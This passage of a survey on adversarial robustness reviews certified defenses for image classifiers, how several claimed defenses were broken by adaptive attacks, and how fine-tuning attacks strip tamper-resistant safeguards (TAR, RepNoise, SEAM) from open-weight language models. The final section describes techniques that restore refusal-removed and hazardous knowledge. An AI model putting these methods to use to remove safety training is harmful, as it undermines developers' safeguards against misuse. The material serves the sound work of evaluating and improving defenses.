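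### Better base classifiers

The theorem applies to any base classifier, so higher certified accuracy has come mostly from base classifiers that classify noisy images more accurately. Ordinary networks do this badly because they are not trained on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on them. Later in 2019, Salman and colleagues added adversarial training, generating the adversarial examples against the smoothed classifier rather than the base classifier. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 from 49% to 56%.

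In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) cleaned each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise, and passed the result to an ordinary classifier. They trained neither model themselves. The denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier, so the theorem still applies. A diffusion model expects the original image scaled by √a, plus noise with variance 1 − a, where a falls as the noise increases. To match this, the defender chooses a so that (1 − a)/a equals σ² and multiplies the noisy copy by √a.

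Diffusion models generate images by removing noise over many steps. Carlini and colleagues used one step, which gives blurrier images but higher accuracy. The many-step process adds fresh noise as it goes and can introduce details that belong to another class. Training the denoiser on the full range of noise levels also helped. On CIFAR-10 with noise of 0.5, a classifier was 72.3% accurate on images cleaned by this denoiser, compared with 60.1% for one trained only at that noise level.

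Denoising still leaves errors that were absent from the classifier's training data. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the classifier on the worst of these errors, using a form of adversarial training in which the adversary controls the noise. The method adjusts the noise in the direction that raises the classifier's loss after denoising, then trains the classifier on the resulting images.

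The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, using the best noise level for each radius. Clean accuracy is for the network with the best result at 0.5.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 67% | 49% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Salman and colleagues, 2019 | 65% | 56% | 37% | 27% | 20% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
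| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 79% | 74% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

The off-the-shelf denoiser helps most at small radii. At a radius of 3.0 it does worse than Salman's network, probably because it generates false content when the noise is very strong. Its results also benefit from a classifier pretrained on much more data than the 2019 networks had.

The 2025 figures come from only 100 test images, so the 74% could be off by eight or nine points in either direction by chance. In the same test, a classifier fine-tuned on ordinary denoised images reached 68%, a difference of six images. The new method did better at all six radii tested, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

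These radii are much larger than those of Lipschitz-bounded networks. At a radius of 1.0, Carlini's defense has 54.3% certified accuracy on ImageNet and Hedayatnia's has 64%, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt. Part of the difference comes from pretraining data, but smoothing clearly gives the strongest l2 certificates on ImageNet when there is enough compute for the votes.

### One noise level for every image

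All the defenses in the table use the same noise level for every image, although a clear photograph may tolerate noise that ruins another. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) lets the noise level vary from image to image. An attacked image might then get a different noise level from the original, so different classifiers would process the two. Sun and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that the certificate remains valid if the noise level is constant throughout the certified region.

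The guarantee comes from smoothing twice. First, a vote using one network selects the noise level and certifies a radius within which that choice stays the same. A second vote then classifies the image at the chosen level and certifies its own radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the two chances of error add up.

On ImageNet, this gives 60.6% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0 and 17.0% at 2.0. At the two smaller radii, that beats the best earlier method with variable noise. In the same comparison, Carlini's defense with noise fixed at 0.5 reached 64.4% and 52.4% at those two radii, but certified nothing at 2.0. With noise fixed at 1.0, it reached 24.0% at a radius of 2.0. So choosing the noise for each image gives one system that works over a wide range of radii, but a suitable fixed level does better at each of these radii.

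*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much larger gains. Its method replaces most of the sampling with a formula that treats the network as linear near the input, which makes certification almost ten times faster. On CIFAR-10, it reports 81.0% certified accuracy at an l1 radius of 3.0, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method it tested. But Cohen's theorem requires a lower bound on the top class's probability, and a linear approximation can overestimate that probability. Without a limit on the approximation error, 81.0% would be an estimate rather than a certified accuracy.

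### Why this noise held

Several defenses that Athalye's group broke in the 2018 audit were also randomized. One, for example, resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Averaging the gradient over several random draws exposed adversarial examples that already existed. Before 2018, other researchers had proposed taking a vote over noisy copies of an input, but they hadn't proved anything about the method.

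In randomized smoothing, the classifier itself averages over random noise. An attacker who does the same can estimate the smoothed classifier's behavior more accurately, but the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the vote shares at every point. The theorem limits how far any allowed change to the input can move those shares, however the attacker finds the change. Lecuyer and colleagues adapted their test attack to the noise, which might have made an ordinary optimization attack fail even if the model was vulnerable, but their certified accuracy did not depend on whether the attack succeeded.

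Smoothing therefore survived because of the mathematical bound its noise distribution puts on the effect of every change within the radius, rather than because of noise alone. Gaussian noise gives an l2 bound, while randomly resizing an image gives no comparable one. The diffusion denoiser adds no guarantee either, and defenses that use one to clean images without the certified vote have only test results to support them. Even with the vote, the guarantee depends on the implementation, and floating-point rounding can cause false certificates here too.

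### Cost, abstentions and errors

A smoothing certificate takes thousands of passes through the network, compared with one for a Lipschitz certificate. Cohen's group needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image on a 2018 graphics card. Carlini's denoiser and classifier process about 825 CIFAR-10 images a second on a newer data-centre chip, so certifying one image with 100,000 noisy copies takes about two minutes. Sun's method takes two votes with 10,000 copies each and needs 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 14.1 seconds for a single vote.

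A prediction without a radius needs far fewer copies, because the system only has to identify the class with the most votes. With 100 copies, Cohen's ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per image and was 65% accurate. It abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close, but the smoothed classifier would have got most of these wrong anyway. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

An attacker can also cause the system to abstain. Just inside the certified radius, the top class may have only slightly more than half the votes. That class is still correct, but its lead is too small to confirm with a sample of ordinary size, so the system abstains. If abstaining is harmful, the defender has to certify a smaller radius within which the lead stays large enough to detect.

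Sampling error can also produce a false certificate, with a probability of at most 0.1% per image at the usual setting. Correcting for this hardly changes the published results. By Cohen's formula, a measured certified accuracy of 49% on 500 images becomes at least 48.0%, with 99.9% confidence.

With the same 100,000 votes, cutting the allowed error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the radius in the worked example by less than 1% and the maximum radius from 3.8σ to 3.6σ. Hu and colleagues consider even one in a thousand unacceptable for security-critical uses and argue that lowering the rate takes significantly more samples, which seems wrong given these figures. The error rate can never reach zero, but the number of passes is the bigger practical problem.

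### Small changes to every pixel

Smoothing gives much weaker guarantees in the l-infinity norm than in the l2 norm. An attacker who changes each of d pixel values by ε moves the image an l2 distance of ε√d. The noise along that direction has standard deviation σ regardless of d, so it masks the same change per pixel less well in a larger image.

Covering every l-infinity change of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 this way requires an l2 radius of 1.74. The best certified accuracy in Sun's main comparison is 8.8% at a radius of 1.75. Networks built for l-infinity certificates reach a little over 40% at 8/255. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, so even an l2 radius of 3.0 only covers l-infinity changes of up to just under 2/255, half the usual ImageNet budget.

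A different noise distribution doesn't solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues showed in 2020 that if the noise is independent and identically distributed across pixels, the largest l-infinity radius that smoothing can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. The same year, Blum and colleagues proved that for noise of any shape, guaranteeing a fixed l-infinity radius for every base classifier requires the noise in almost every pixel to grow with √d, until it obscures the image. Lecuyer and colleagues had already found their l-infinity bounds too loose for a practical defense.

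Higher resolution partly compensates, because neighbouring pixels carry similar information. Cohen and colleagues showed that doubling an image's width and height can double the l2 radius, because a classifier that first averages each block of four pixels can tolerate twice the noise. But √d also doubles, so the l-infinity radius, which is the l2 radius divided by √d, stays the same.

Both impossibility results apply to certificates that must hold for every possible base classifier. A certificate that used more information about the particular network might do better, but computing it would require analysing the network's internals, which smoothing was meant to avoid.

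### The shadow attack

In 2020, Ghiasi and colleagues introduced the shadow attack, which targets the way people use certificates. It searches for a change that makes a certified classifier choose the wrong class with high confidence. The attack penalizes abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, large colour shifts, and unequal changes to the three colour channels, but it sets no limit on the size of the change. The result often looks like the original picture under a soft shadow or a slight tint.

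Such a change can be very large in the l2 norm while people still recognize the picture. Darkening a tenth of an ImageNet picture by a tenth of the brightness range gives an l2 distance of about 12, nineteen times the radius in the worked example. The attack can therefore move the image far from any decision boundary, where nearly all the noisy copies get the same wrong class and the certifier returns a large radius. Ghiasi's group obtained certificates for wrong labels with radii about as large as those for unaltered images, or larger. The attack also worked on networks trained with bound propagation.

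This is consistent with the theorem. The certificate is for the attacked image, and it correctly guarantees that every image within the radius gets the same label. The original image lies well outside that radius. The attack also exceeds the l2 budget, so it doesn't break the defense within its threat model.

Suppose a user sees only the image that arrives, and its certified radius is 0.64. If an attacker changed the original by less than 0.64, the original lies within the certified region and has the same label, which is correct if the classifier was right about the original. This reasoning depends on a limit that real attackers don't have to respect, so a certificate doesn't prove that nobody has tampered with the image successfully. A system that accepts certified inputs and rejects the rest would accept the shadowed images.

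No certificate covers every change that people would overlook. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) defines attacks more broadly, allowing any image that people would still accept as showing the same thing. This definition is closer to what a user cares about, but nobody can specify that set of images precisely enough to prove a theorem about it.

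## Three defenses that stated their threat model and still broke

The defenses that held up have exact threat models and visibly reduce accuracy or increase computing time. These traits don't guarantee robustness, because thermometer encoding, k-Winners-Take-All and diffusion purification had both and still broke. Their papers claimed robustness to a white-box attacker with an l-infinity budget of about 8/255 on CIFAR-10, but each defense lost more than 20 points of robust accuracy when outside researchers tested that claim.

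### Thermometer encoding

Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, started from a common explanation of adversarial examples, which is that networks respond nearly linearly to each input value, so thousands of tiny changes in the right directions add up to a large change in the output. Their defense breaks this linearity by replacing each pixel value with a row of digits that fills up like a thermometer. With ten levels, the k-th digit is 1 if the value is above k/10 and 0 otherwise, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The network has a separate weight for each digit, so its response to brightness can change by a different amount at each level.

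The encoding multiplies the number of inputs by the number of levels. Buckman's group also used adversarial training, which adds more computation. Ordinary PGD can't work on zeros and ones, so they built an attack called LS-PGA, which searches over the codes, and trained the network on examples generated with seven steps of it.

The claimed results were very good. According to Athalye and colleagues, the encoding alone kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, without adversarial training. Buckman and colleagues reported 79.16% with adversarial training added, up from a previous best of 50.00%. On MNIST, which left less room for improvement, they reported 94.30%, up from 93.20%.

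In the paper's own tests, adversarial examples made using only a separate, ordinary adversarially trained network reduced the defended network's accuracy to 67%. The white-box attack reduced it only to 80%, so that attack must have missed many adversarial examples.

Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% accuracy with LS-PGA, then reduced it to 30% with their own attack. Without adversarial training, the encoding had 1% accuracy at half the budget and 0% at the full budget, so it added nothing measurable to an undefended network. Adversarial training alone kept 47% in the same audit, 17 points more than the combination, because training on LS-PGA's weak examples had not prepared the combined defense for a stronger attack. Athalye's group tested each defense only on the hardest dataset in that defense's paper, so it did not examine the MNIST claim.

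### How the attacker got a gradient back

Athalye's group used their backward pass differentiable approximation attack. It keeps the real encoding when computing the network's output and replaces it with a smooth function only in the backward pass, which computes the gradient.

With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.68 is encoded as 1111110000, as is every other value between 0.6 and 0.7. A tiny change to the pixel doesn't change the code, so the true gradient is zero. The rest of the network is ordinary, so the attacker can still compute how the loss depends on each of the ten digits and lacks only a usable gradient from the digits back to the pixel.

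For that link, Athalye's group replaced each jump with a ramp that is zero below the digit's threshold and rises steadily above it. At 0.68, the ramps for the first six digits have a slope of 1 and the other four have a slope of 0. The attacker therefore sums the loss gradients of the first six digits and moves the pixel in the direction of the sum. If the sum is positive, the pixel can rise to 0.711 within the budget, which takes it past 0.7 and turns the seventh digit into a 1.

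The estimate is crude because it adds up the effects of six digits that stay the same and leaves out the seventh, which is the one that changes. The attack makes up for this by running for more iterations than ordinary PGD usually needs.

An attacker who uses the ramps in both passes is attacking a different, smoother network, and the resulting adversarial examples often don't work on the real one. Athalye and colleagues found this approach many times less effective against thermometer encoding, and completely ineffective against another defense in the audit.

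An attacker doesn't have to design anything like the ramps to get past a filter. Attackers defeated JPEG compression and colour-depth reduction, both part of a 2018 defense for ImageNet, just by treating each filter as if it changed nothing.

### k-Winners-Take-All

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) designed the next defense, in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, to withstand the methods of the 2018 audit, which was well known by then. They asked whether a network's adversarial examples could be "evasive rather than eliminated", and were unusually open about masking gradients on purpose.

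They made a small change to the network, replacing every ReLU with a function called k-WTA, which keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. In the main setting, k is a tenth of the layer's size, so a layer with 1,000 outputs keeps 100.

Suppose a layer has the outputs 3.00, 1.02, 1.00 and 0.20, and k is 2. The function keeps 3.00 and 1.02. A neuron in the next layer has weights 0, 5, −5 and 0, so it receives 5 × 1.02 = 5.1. If an attacker lowers the second output from 1.02 to 0.99, the function keeps the third instead, and the neuron receives −5.0. With a ReLU, all four values would pass through, and the same change would move the neuron's input only from 0.1 to −0.05.

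Xiao's group proved that in a wide enough layer with random weights, nearly any change in the direction of the input alters the set of winners. The network's output therefore jumps at densely packed points around every image, and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the output a short distance away. They also argued that the approximation used against thermometer encoding would fail, because they knew of no smooth substitute for k-WTA, and any substitute would have to be used in every layer, so its errors would build up.

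Such a network can still be trained, even though training also needs gradients. Xiao and colleagues explain that a small change to the weights alters the winners for only a few training images at a time, so the jumps almost disappear in the total loss over all the images. An attacker works on a single image, so the jumps remain.

The threat model was a white-box attacker with an l-infinity budget of 0.031. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results that Xiao and colleagues reported. Robust accuracy is the lowest accuracy under any of several attacks.

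| Network and training | Clean accuracy, ReLU | Robust accuracy, ReLU | Clean accuracy, k-WTA | Robust accuracy, k-WTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 92.9% | 0.0% | 89.3% | 13.1% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 83.5% | 43.6% | 78.9% | 50.7% |
| DenseNet-121, adversarial | 84.2% | 46.3% | 81.6% | 52.4% |

The defense lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 to 4.6 points and needed almost no extra computation, and Xiao's group described it as coming "almost for free". The evaluation was reasonably careful by the standards of the time. It covered several networks, training methods and attacks, used a public attack library, and included the check that had exposed thermometer encoding, which compares transferred examples with white-box attacks. k-WTA passed because the transferred examples did less damage.

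That check was weaker than it looked, because the success of transferred examples depends on how closely the attacker's network resembles the target, and two networks trained from different starting points can differ greatly internally. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't refute a claimed robust accuracy of around 50%. Xiao's group had not tried attacks that query the defended network itself. Their white-box attacks also ran for only 20 to 40 steps, and two of them looked for small l2 changes although the claim was about the l-infinity norm.

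### Two retests of k-WTA

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the released DenseNet-121. The model classified 79.28% of clean images correctly, compared with 81.6% in the original paper.

| Test of the DenseNet-121 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 52.4% |
| PGD with cross-entropy | 39.99% |
| PGD with the loss that ignores scale | 32.34% |
| Search for the smallest change | 79.28% |
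| Square Attack, 5,000 queries | 20.44% |
| All four attacks in AutoAttack | 18.50% |
| Square Attack, 10 runs of 10,000 queries (500 images) | 8.0% |

The attack that searches for the smallest change relies on gradients and didn't fool the network on a single image. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did better than all the others. PGD, unusually, worked better with extremely large steps than with small ones. Croce and Hein suggest that PGD with such large steps is a kind of random search. This network later prompted RobustBench's warning about results where Square Attack is the strongest attack.

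Tramèr's group designed an attack specifically for this defense, using two ResNet-18 networks released by Xiao's group. They first ran ordinary PGD for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss jumped up and down without rising reliably, and PGD seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the loss close to a few images and saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps. Even a change of less than 0.1% could cause a jump.

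The slope underfoot on a staircase is zero, but comparing the heights of points several steps apart shows which way is up. The attack similarly estimates the average gradient of the loss around the image, using 20,000 copies with random noise added, and moves the image in that direction at each iteration. The noise is as large as the whole perturbation budget, so the jumps in the loss largely cancel out and the overall trend remains.

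After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the network with ordinary training and 0.16% for the adversarially trained network, which had a claimed accuracy of 50.0%.

Square Attack reduced the DenseNet-121's accuracy to 8.0% with at most 100,000 queries per image, so the computation spent on two million noisy copies per image isn't evidence that the defense made the network robust. Adversarial examples were numerous all along. The proof about densely packed jumps describes where the gradient is useless, but it doesn't establish that the network answers correctly.

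The result is also much worse than for adversarial training without k-WTA, which kept 43.6% on the same kind of network in Xiao's own tests. A stronger attack would lower that figure too, but not to near zero. As with thermometer encoding, the likely cause is the attack used in training. Eight steps of PGD mostly miss the worst points on such a jagged loss, so the network never learned to handle them. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the jumps may even create new errors by disturbing the scores of images that an ordinary network would classify correctly and confidently.

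### Averaging over randomness

The averaging step comes from attacks on randomized defenses, where the attacker tries to raise the average loss over all random draws. The gradient of that average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from a sample of draws.

One defense in the 2018 audit scaled each ImageNet picture to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame. This allows about 12,500 combinations, and the defenders thought an attack over so many would be "computationally impossible". Their strongest attack used a small fixed set of combinations and left 32.8% accuracy. Athalye's group showed that an attacker can sample the combinations at random instead of going through them all. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even when they counted it as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong ten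 times out of ten.

Averaging can also fail if the attack has the wrong goal. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defense that adds noise to an image and rejects it if the class scores shift too much. The defense had withstood PGD with averaging in its original evaluation. PGD pushes the network's confidence in the wrong class as high as it can, and the defense could detect the images by this abnormal confidence. Tramèr's group instead made each attacked image match the scores of an ordinary image from another class, and averaged that goal over the noise. The attack fooled the classifier every time, and the defense detected none of the attacked images.

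### Diffusion purification

Testing a defense that transforms the image and adds randomness requires both tools. Purification defenses use a generative model, trained to produce realistic images, to remove an attacker's changes before an ordinary classifier processes the image. The hope is that adversarial images lie outside the range of natural ones and that the model will move them back into it.

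Two early purification defenses did badly in the 2018 audit. One of them, PixelDefend, searched for the most probable image within the perturbation budget around the input. It claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 with a normally trained classifier. PixelDefend dismissed attacks on the whole system as impractical because the gradient vanishes as it passes back through the long purification process. Athalye's group approximated the gradient in the backward pass and reduced accuracy to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network gave no extra robustness.

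The other, Defense-GAN, replaced each image with a similar one that its generator could produce. On MNIST, Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images. Even a perfect purifier would return these images unchanged and so fail to stop the attack. The actual purifier was imperfect and often altered them, and the attack succeeded only 45% of the time.

Nie and colleagues revived the idea in 2022 with diffusion models, which generate much better images. Their method adds enough random noise to the input to drown out the attacker's changes, but not so much that it erases the picture. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier labels the result. The classifier needs no retraining, but every CIFAR-10 image takes about a hundred passes through a large generative model before classification, and clean accuracy drops to about 90%.

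Nie's group claimed about 71% robust accuracy at 8/255, roughly what the best adversarially trained network reached a year later. They tested against adaptive attacks by running AutoAttack on the whole system, averaging over the randomness, and computing gradients through the purification process. Storing every intermediate result of such a long process takes a lot of memory, so they used a method that reconstructs the results during the backward pass. The reconstruction introduces small numerical errors that affect the gradient.

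Two groups re-examined the claim in 2023. Lee and Kim computed the gradient directly through a shortened version of the purification process and used PGD with averaging, which was stronger here than AutoAttack. Kang and colleagues found another way to save memory and added a loss at intermediate steps, so that the attack didn't depend only on a signal from the end. Each attack left the same classifier with about 47% accuracy. The agreement between two different methods might suggest that the true value was close to that.

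In 2025, Kassis and colleagues found further errors in how earlier work had computed gradients, and they objected to how it had counted successes. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of nine sources on robustness testing, reports their finding that the defense collapses once the gradients are correct and the test samples the randomness properly. It also reports that a separate framework, DiffHammer, confirmed the result.

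The counting matters because purification gives a different output every time. Earlier tests purified each attacked image once and checked the answer, but an attacker who can resubmit the same image needs only one failure. If the system classifies an attacked image correctly 80% of the time, it has only an 11% chance of doing so ten times in a row. Counting a single failure as a break is much stricter on the defense than the rule Athalye's group used against random resizing, where the attack had to succeed all ten times.

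### Broken or partly surviving?

Diffusion purification broke by the definition used for the other defenses. Its estimated robustness fell from 71% to 47%, far more than a few points, within the stated budget and under the original counting rule. Each better way of computing the gradient has lowered the estimate, as one would expect if much of the original robustness came from the gradient being hard to compute. Kassis's group argue that the attack steers the diffusion model itself toward images of the wrong class, which would make the purifier a second target instead of a protection.

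The purification defense arguably survived in part. Its classifier had ordinary training and would score about 0% alone, so the 47% that remained in 2023 came from purification. k-WTA and thermometer encoding added no comparable robustness. The system can also purify an image many times and take a majority vote, which removes the advantage of resubmitting an image. Kassis's group found that the vote kept some robustness against attacks within the usual norms, but they defeated it with changes limited by visibility instead of by the l-infinity norm. That attack matters to anyone who wants to use the defense, but it falls outside the original claim's threat model.

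Unlike the vote in randomized smoothing, this vote provides no robustness certificate. It also multiplies an already large amount of computation. Processing a hundred copies of a CIFAR-10 image would take about 10,000 passes through the diffusion model.

There is little sign that defenders reject the attacks. Talluri lists the viability of diffusion purification among five contradictions in the literature, but cites only earlier work in its favour and attributes the disagreement to incorrect gradients. The review covers only nine sources, so it could easily have missed a rebuttal. Some researchers have instead tried to repair the method. Lee and Kim proposed adding the noise more gradually over several rounds of purification. They reported about 56% accuracy under their own attack, but that result predates the corrected gradients of 2025.

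The 71% claim appears to have failed, but the defense still seems to provide a smaller, uncertain amount of protection. That amount depends on how many times the attacker may try and how many copies the defender purifies. The 2022 threat model set an l-infinity limit on changes to the image but didn't specify either number.

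## Training language models against simulated tampering

The attacks on image classifiers changed only the input, but an attacker with an open-weight language model can also change the weights. The developer has usually trained the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who downloads the weights can train it further (fine-tuning) until it stops refusing, often within a handful of steps. The developer of a closed model can also filter requests or block an account, but neither works on a copy running on someone else's computer. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) concludes that there are few ways to defend open-weight models and many ways to undo their safeguards. A safeguard that withstands changes to the weights is called tamper-resistant.

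*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a method that simulates tampering during training, much as Mądry's group simulated attacks on images.

### The attacker TAR assumes

TAR's threat model gives the attacker full access to the weights but limited compute. The attacker may fine-tune the model for, say, 500 steps, but will not use a significant fraction of the compute that went into its original training, since with that much they could train their own model without safeguards. The threat model does not cover attacks that only change the prompt.

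Athalye's group had ruled out claims of this kind for image classifiers. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) are more lenient in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, and compare such claims to the ratings of burglary safes. One standard rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful to a buyer because it specifies the tools and the time. For TAR, the tools are fine-tuning runs and the time is a number of training steps. The first release claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps, tested with 28 attacks. The revised paper claims resistance for hundreds of steps, tested with up to 26 attacks.

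The main experiments try to remove knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measure what remains with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions are a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and random guessing scores 25%.

### Two nested loops

TAR first applies an ordinary safeguard, which trains the model to respond to dangerous text with random-looking internal activations. This alone cuts accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 70.5% to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks bring it back to 61.6% on average. The second stage is supposed to make the safeguard last. It consists of 750 updates, each of which works like this:

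1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At several points along this run, compute a loss that is high if the copy has recovered the dangerous knowledge, and take its gradient.
3. On the original weights, take the gradient of a second loss, which protects the model's other abilities.
4. Discard the copy and adjust the original weights to lower a weighted sum of the two losses.

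The simulated attack is the inner loop and the update of the original weights is the outer loop. Together they aim at

min over θ of λ · E[ T(attack(θ)) ] + R(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after an attack that started from θ, T is the tamper-resistance loss, and R is the retain loss. E is an average over a list of sampled attacks, whereas Mądry's objective takes a maximum over everything the attacker may do.

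The retain loss combines the usual language-modelling loss on harmless text with a penalty for any change in the model's internal activations on that text from their values before this stage.

In step 4, TAR applies a gradient measured at the attacked weights to the original weights, as though the attack would make the same change from any starting point. PGD training uses a similar shortcut, which Danskin's theorem supports when the attack reaches a maximum. The theorem doesn't apply to TAR, because a fine-tuning attack stops wherever its steps run out and lowers a different loss from the one the defender measures.

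A toy case shows the shortcut's error. Suppose the model has a single weight, the attacker's loss is half the squared distance to a target value, and each step covers 1% of the remaining distance. If the defender moves the starting point by 1, the end point moves by 0.53 after a 64-step attack and by only 0.00004 after 1,000 steps. The shortcut assumes it moves by 1 in both cases. Real losses have many local minima, so the starting point matters more than it does here, but a defender can rely less on its effect as the attack gets longer.

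### Flattening the attacker's progress

Tamirisa's group tried the obvious tamper-resistance loss, which is the attacker's own loss with the sign reversed. They found that the model learned to make the attacker's loss very high for the first few steps but left it low afterwards. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the model can raise it by giving the correct word a tiny probability. A probability of 0.01%, for example, produces a loss of 9.2. The attacker's first few updates reverse this increase.

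TAR instead rewards entropy, which is highest when the attacked model spreads its probability evenly over all words. With a vocabulary of four words, the attacker's loss would then be only 1.39. But entropy has a maximum, and in training the model eventually reached high entropy throughout the simulated attack. A version of TAR for refusals uses a preference loss, which rewards the attacked model for still rating a refusal above a harmful answer.

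The table gives the revised paper's results, with accuracies averaged over all test attacks. General knowledge means accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, excluding the subjects close to the restricted one.

| Subject | Undefended | Best earlier safeguard, after attack | TAR, after attack | General knowledge, undefended | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
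| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

Training against simulated tampering lowers general-knowledge scores by 10.6 points on average. The weight λ controls the trade-off between general knowledge and tamper resistance, like β in TRADES. In the biosecurity case, lowering λ from 4 to 1 raises the general-knowledge score by 7.8 points, but also raises accuracy on dangerous questions after an attack by 4.7 points. Harmless fine-tuning still works. Training the biosecurity model on economics texts raised its economics score by five points and its score on the dangerous questions by two.

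The claimed benefit was much smaller for refusals. After tampering, the TAR model produced harmful answers in 63.9% of attempts to elicit them, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

Two further experiments in the paper show how much the protection depends on the simulated attacks. Lengthening those attacks from 8 steps to 64 extended the period in which a real attack made no progress. When one kind of attack broke an early version, Tamirisa and colleagues added it to the simulated attacks, and the accuracy it recovered then fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. They present this as evidence that such weaknesses can be fixed, but it also means that the defense did not cover this attack until they trained against it.

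### New seeds, old attacks

Using the released biosecurity model and the original code, Qi and colleagues ran three of the original attacks five times each, with the training data in a different random order each time. According to the first release, two of these attacks had failed completely and one had recovered about 45% accuracy. Those figures fell within the range of the new runs. But an attacker can try again, so the best run is what counts, and for all three attacks it recovered more than 60%, not far below the undefended model's score.

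The original tests missed this because of a software fault. A default setting overrode the random seeds, so the test attacks went through their data in orders that the simulated attacks had already used. Tamirisa's group confirmed the fault, reran its experiments, and found that resistance was consistent for 500 steps but varied widely by 1,000.

Other small changes weakened the safeguard even more. When Qi's group replaced the original training code with a widely used public library, the attacks succeeded more consistently. A modest change to the training schedule made one of them succeed nearly every time. A common, less compute-intensive form of fine-tuning also largely broke the safeguard, as the original paper had reported, but it accounted for only two of the 28 attacks, so the average could still look like a success. For example, if 26 attacks leave accuracy at 30% and two bring it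 to 65%, the average is 32.5%.

Qi and colleagues also investigated why TAR resists some attacks. In the attacks that failed, the gradients were huge in the first few steps and the loss rose sharply. They suspect that these oversized updates damage the model before the attack can make progress. When they changed the attack to prevent this, the loss fell smoothly and most of the knowledge came back. This closely resembles gradient masking, because the defense makes the first steps misleading while weights that restore the dangerous knowledge remain easy to reach.

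Nor had the knowledge gone anywhere. Fine-tuning the model only on harmless text, from the set that TAR was supposed to preserve, also restored much of its accuracy on the dangerous questions. An earlier release of the model would even give it up without any training, since a different question format raised accuracy from about 25% to over 45%. (Leaving the knowledge out of the original training data avoids this problem, because then there is nothing to uncover.)

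The original claim of 5,000 steps failed. Qi's attacks don't refute the revised paper's narrower claim of 500 steps, because they all ran for 1,000. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that the narrower claim still has an exception for fine-tuning that uses less compute.

### What the general-knowledge score missed

MMLU made TAR's cost look moderate. Qi and colleagues tested the same model more widely, and the rest of the picture is much worse.

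| Test | Before TAR | After TAR |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Difficult reasoning (BBH) | 56.1% | 24.9% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 32.2% |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 18.8% |

The model often produced nonsense when these tests asked for a written answer, a failure that four-option multiple choice hides. It also garbled its replies to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?". The last two rows show that TAR made the model more willing to answer harmful requests in general, probably because the extra training weakened its original tendency to refuse.

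### Other mechanisms

Most related methods simulate less of the attack than TAR does, or none of it. RepNoise uses no simulated attacker and pushes the model's internal representations of harmful requests toward random noise. Its original tests always used the attack's training data in the same order. Qi's group changed the order and found that, in two of the three settings tested, the worst of five runs left the model about as harmful as an undefended model after the same attack.

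Booster simulates a single attack step and looks for weights that harmful data hardly affect. Vaccine disturbs the model's activations instead of its weights. AntiDote trains a second network to generate harmful weight changes and trains the model to withstand them. SEAM tries to arrange the weights so that training the model toward harmful behaviour also reduces its general competence. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that weight changes requiring no further training, which TAR doesn't simulate, also undermine SEAM and, to a lesser degree, TAR.

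### Nine attacks on 21 models

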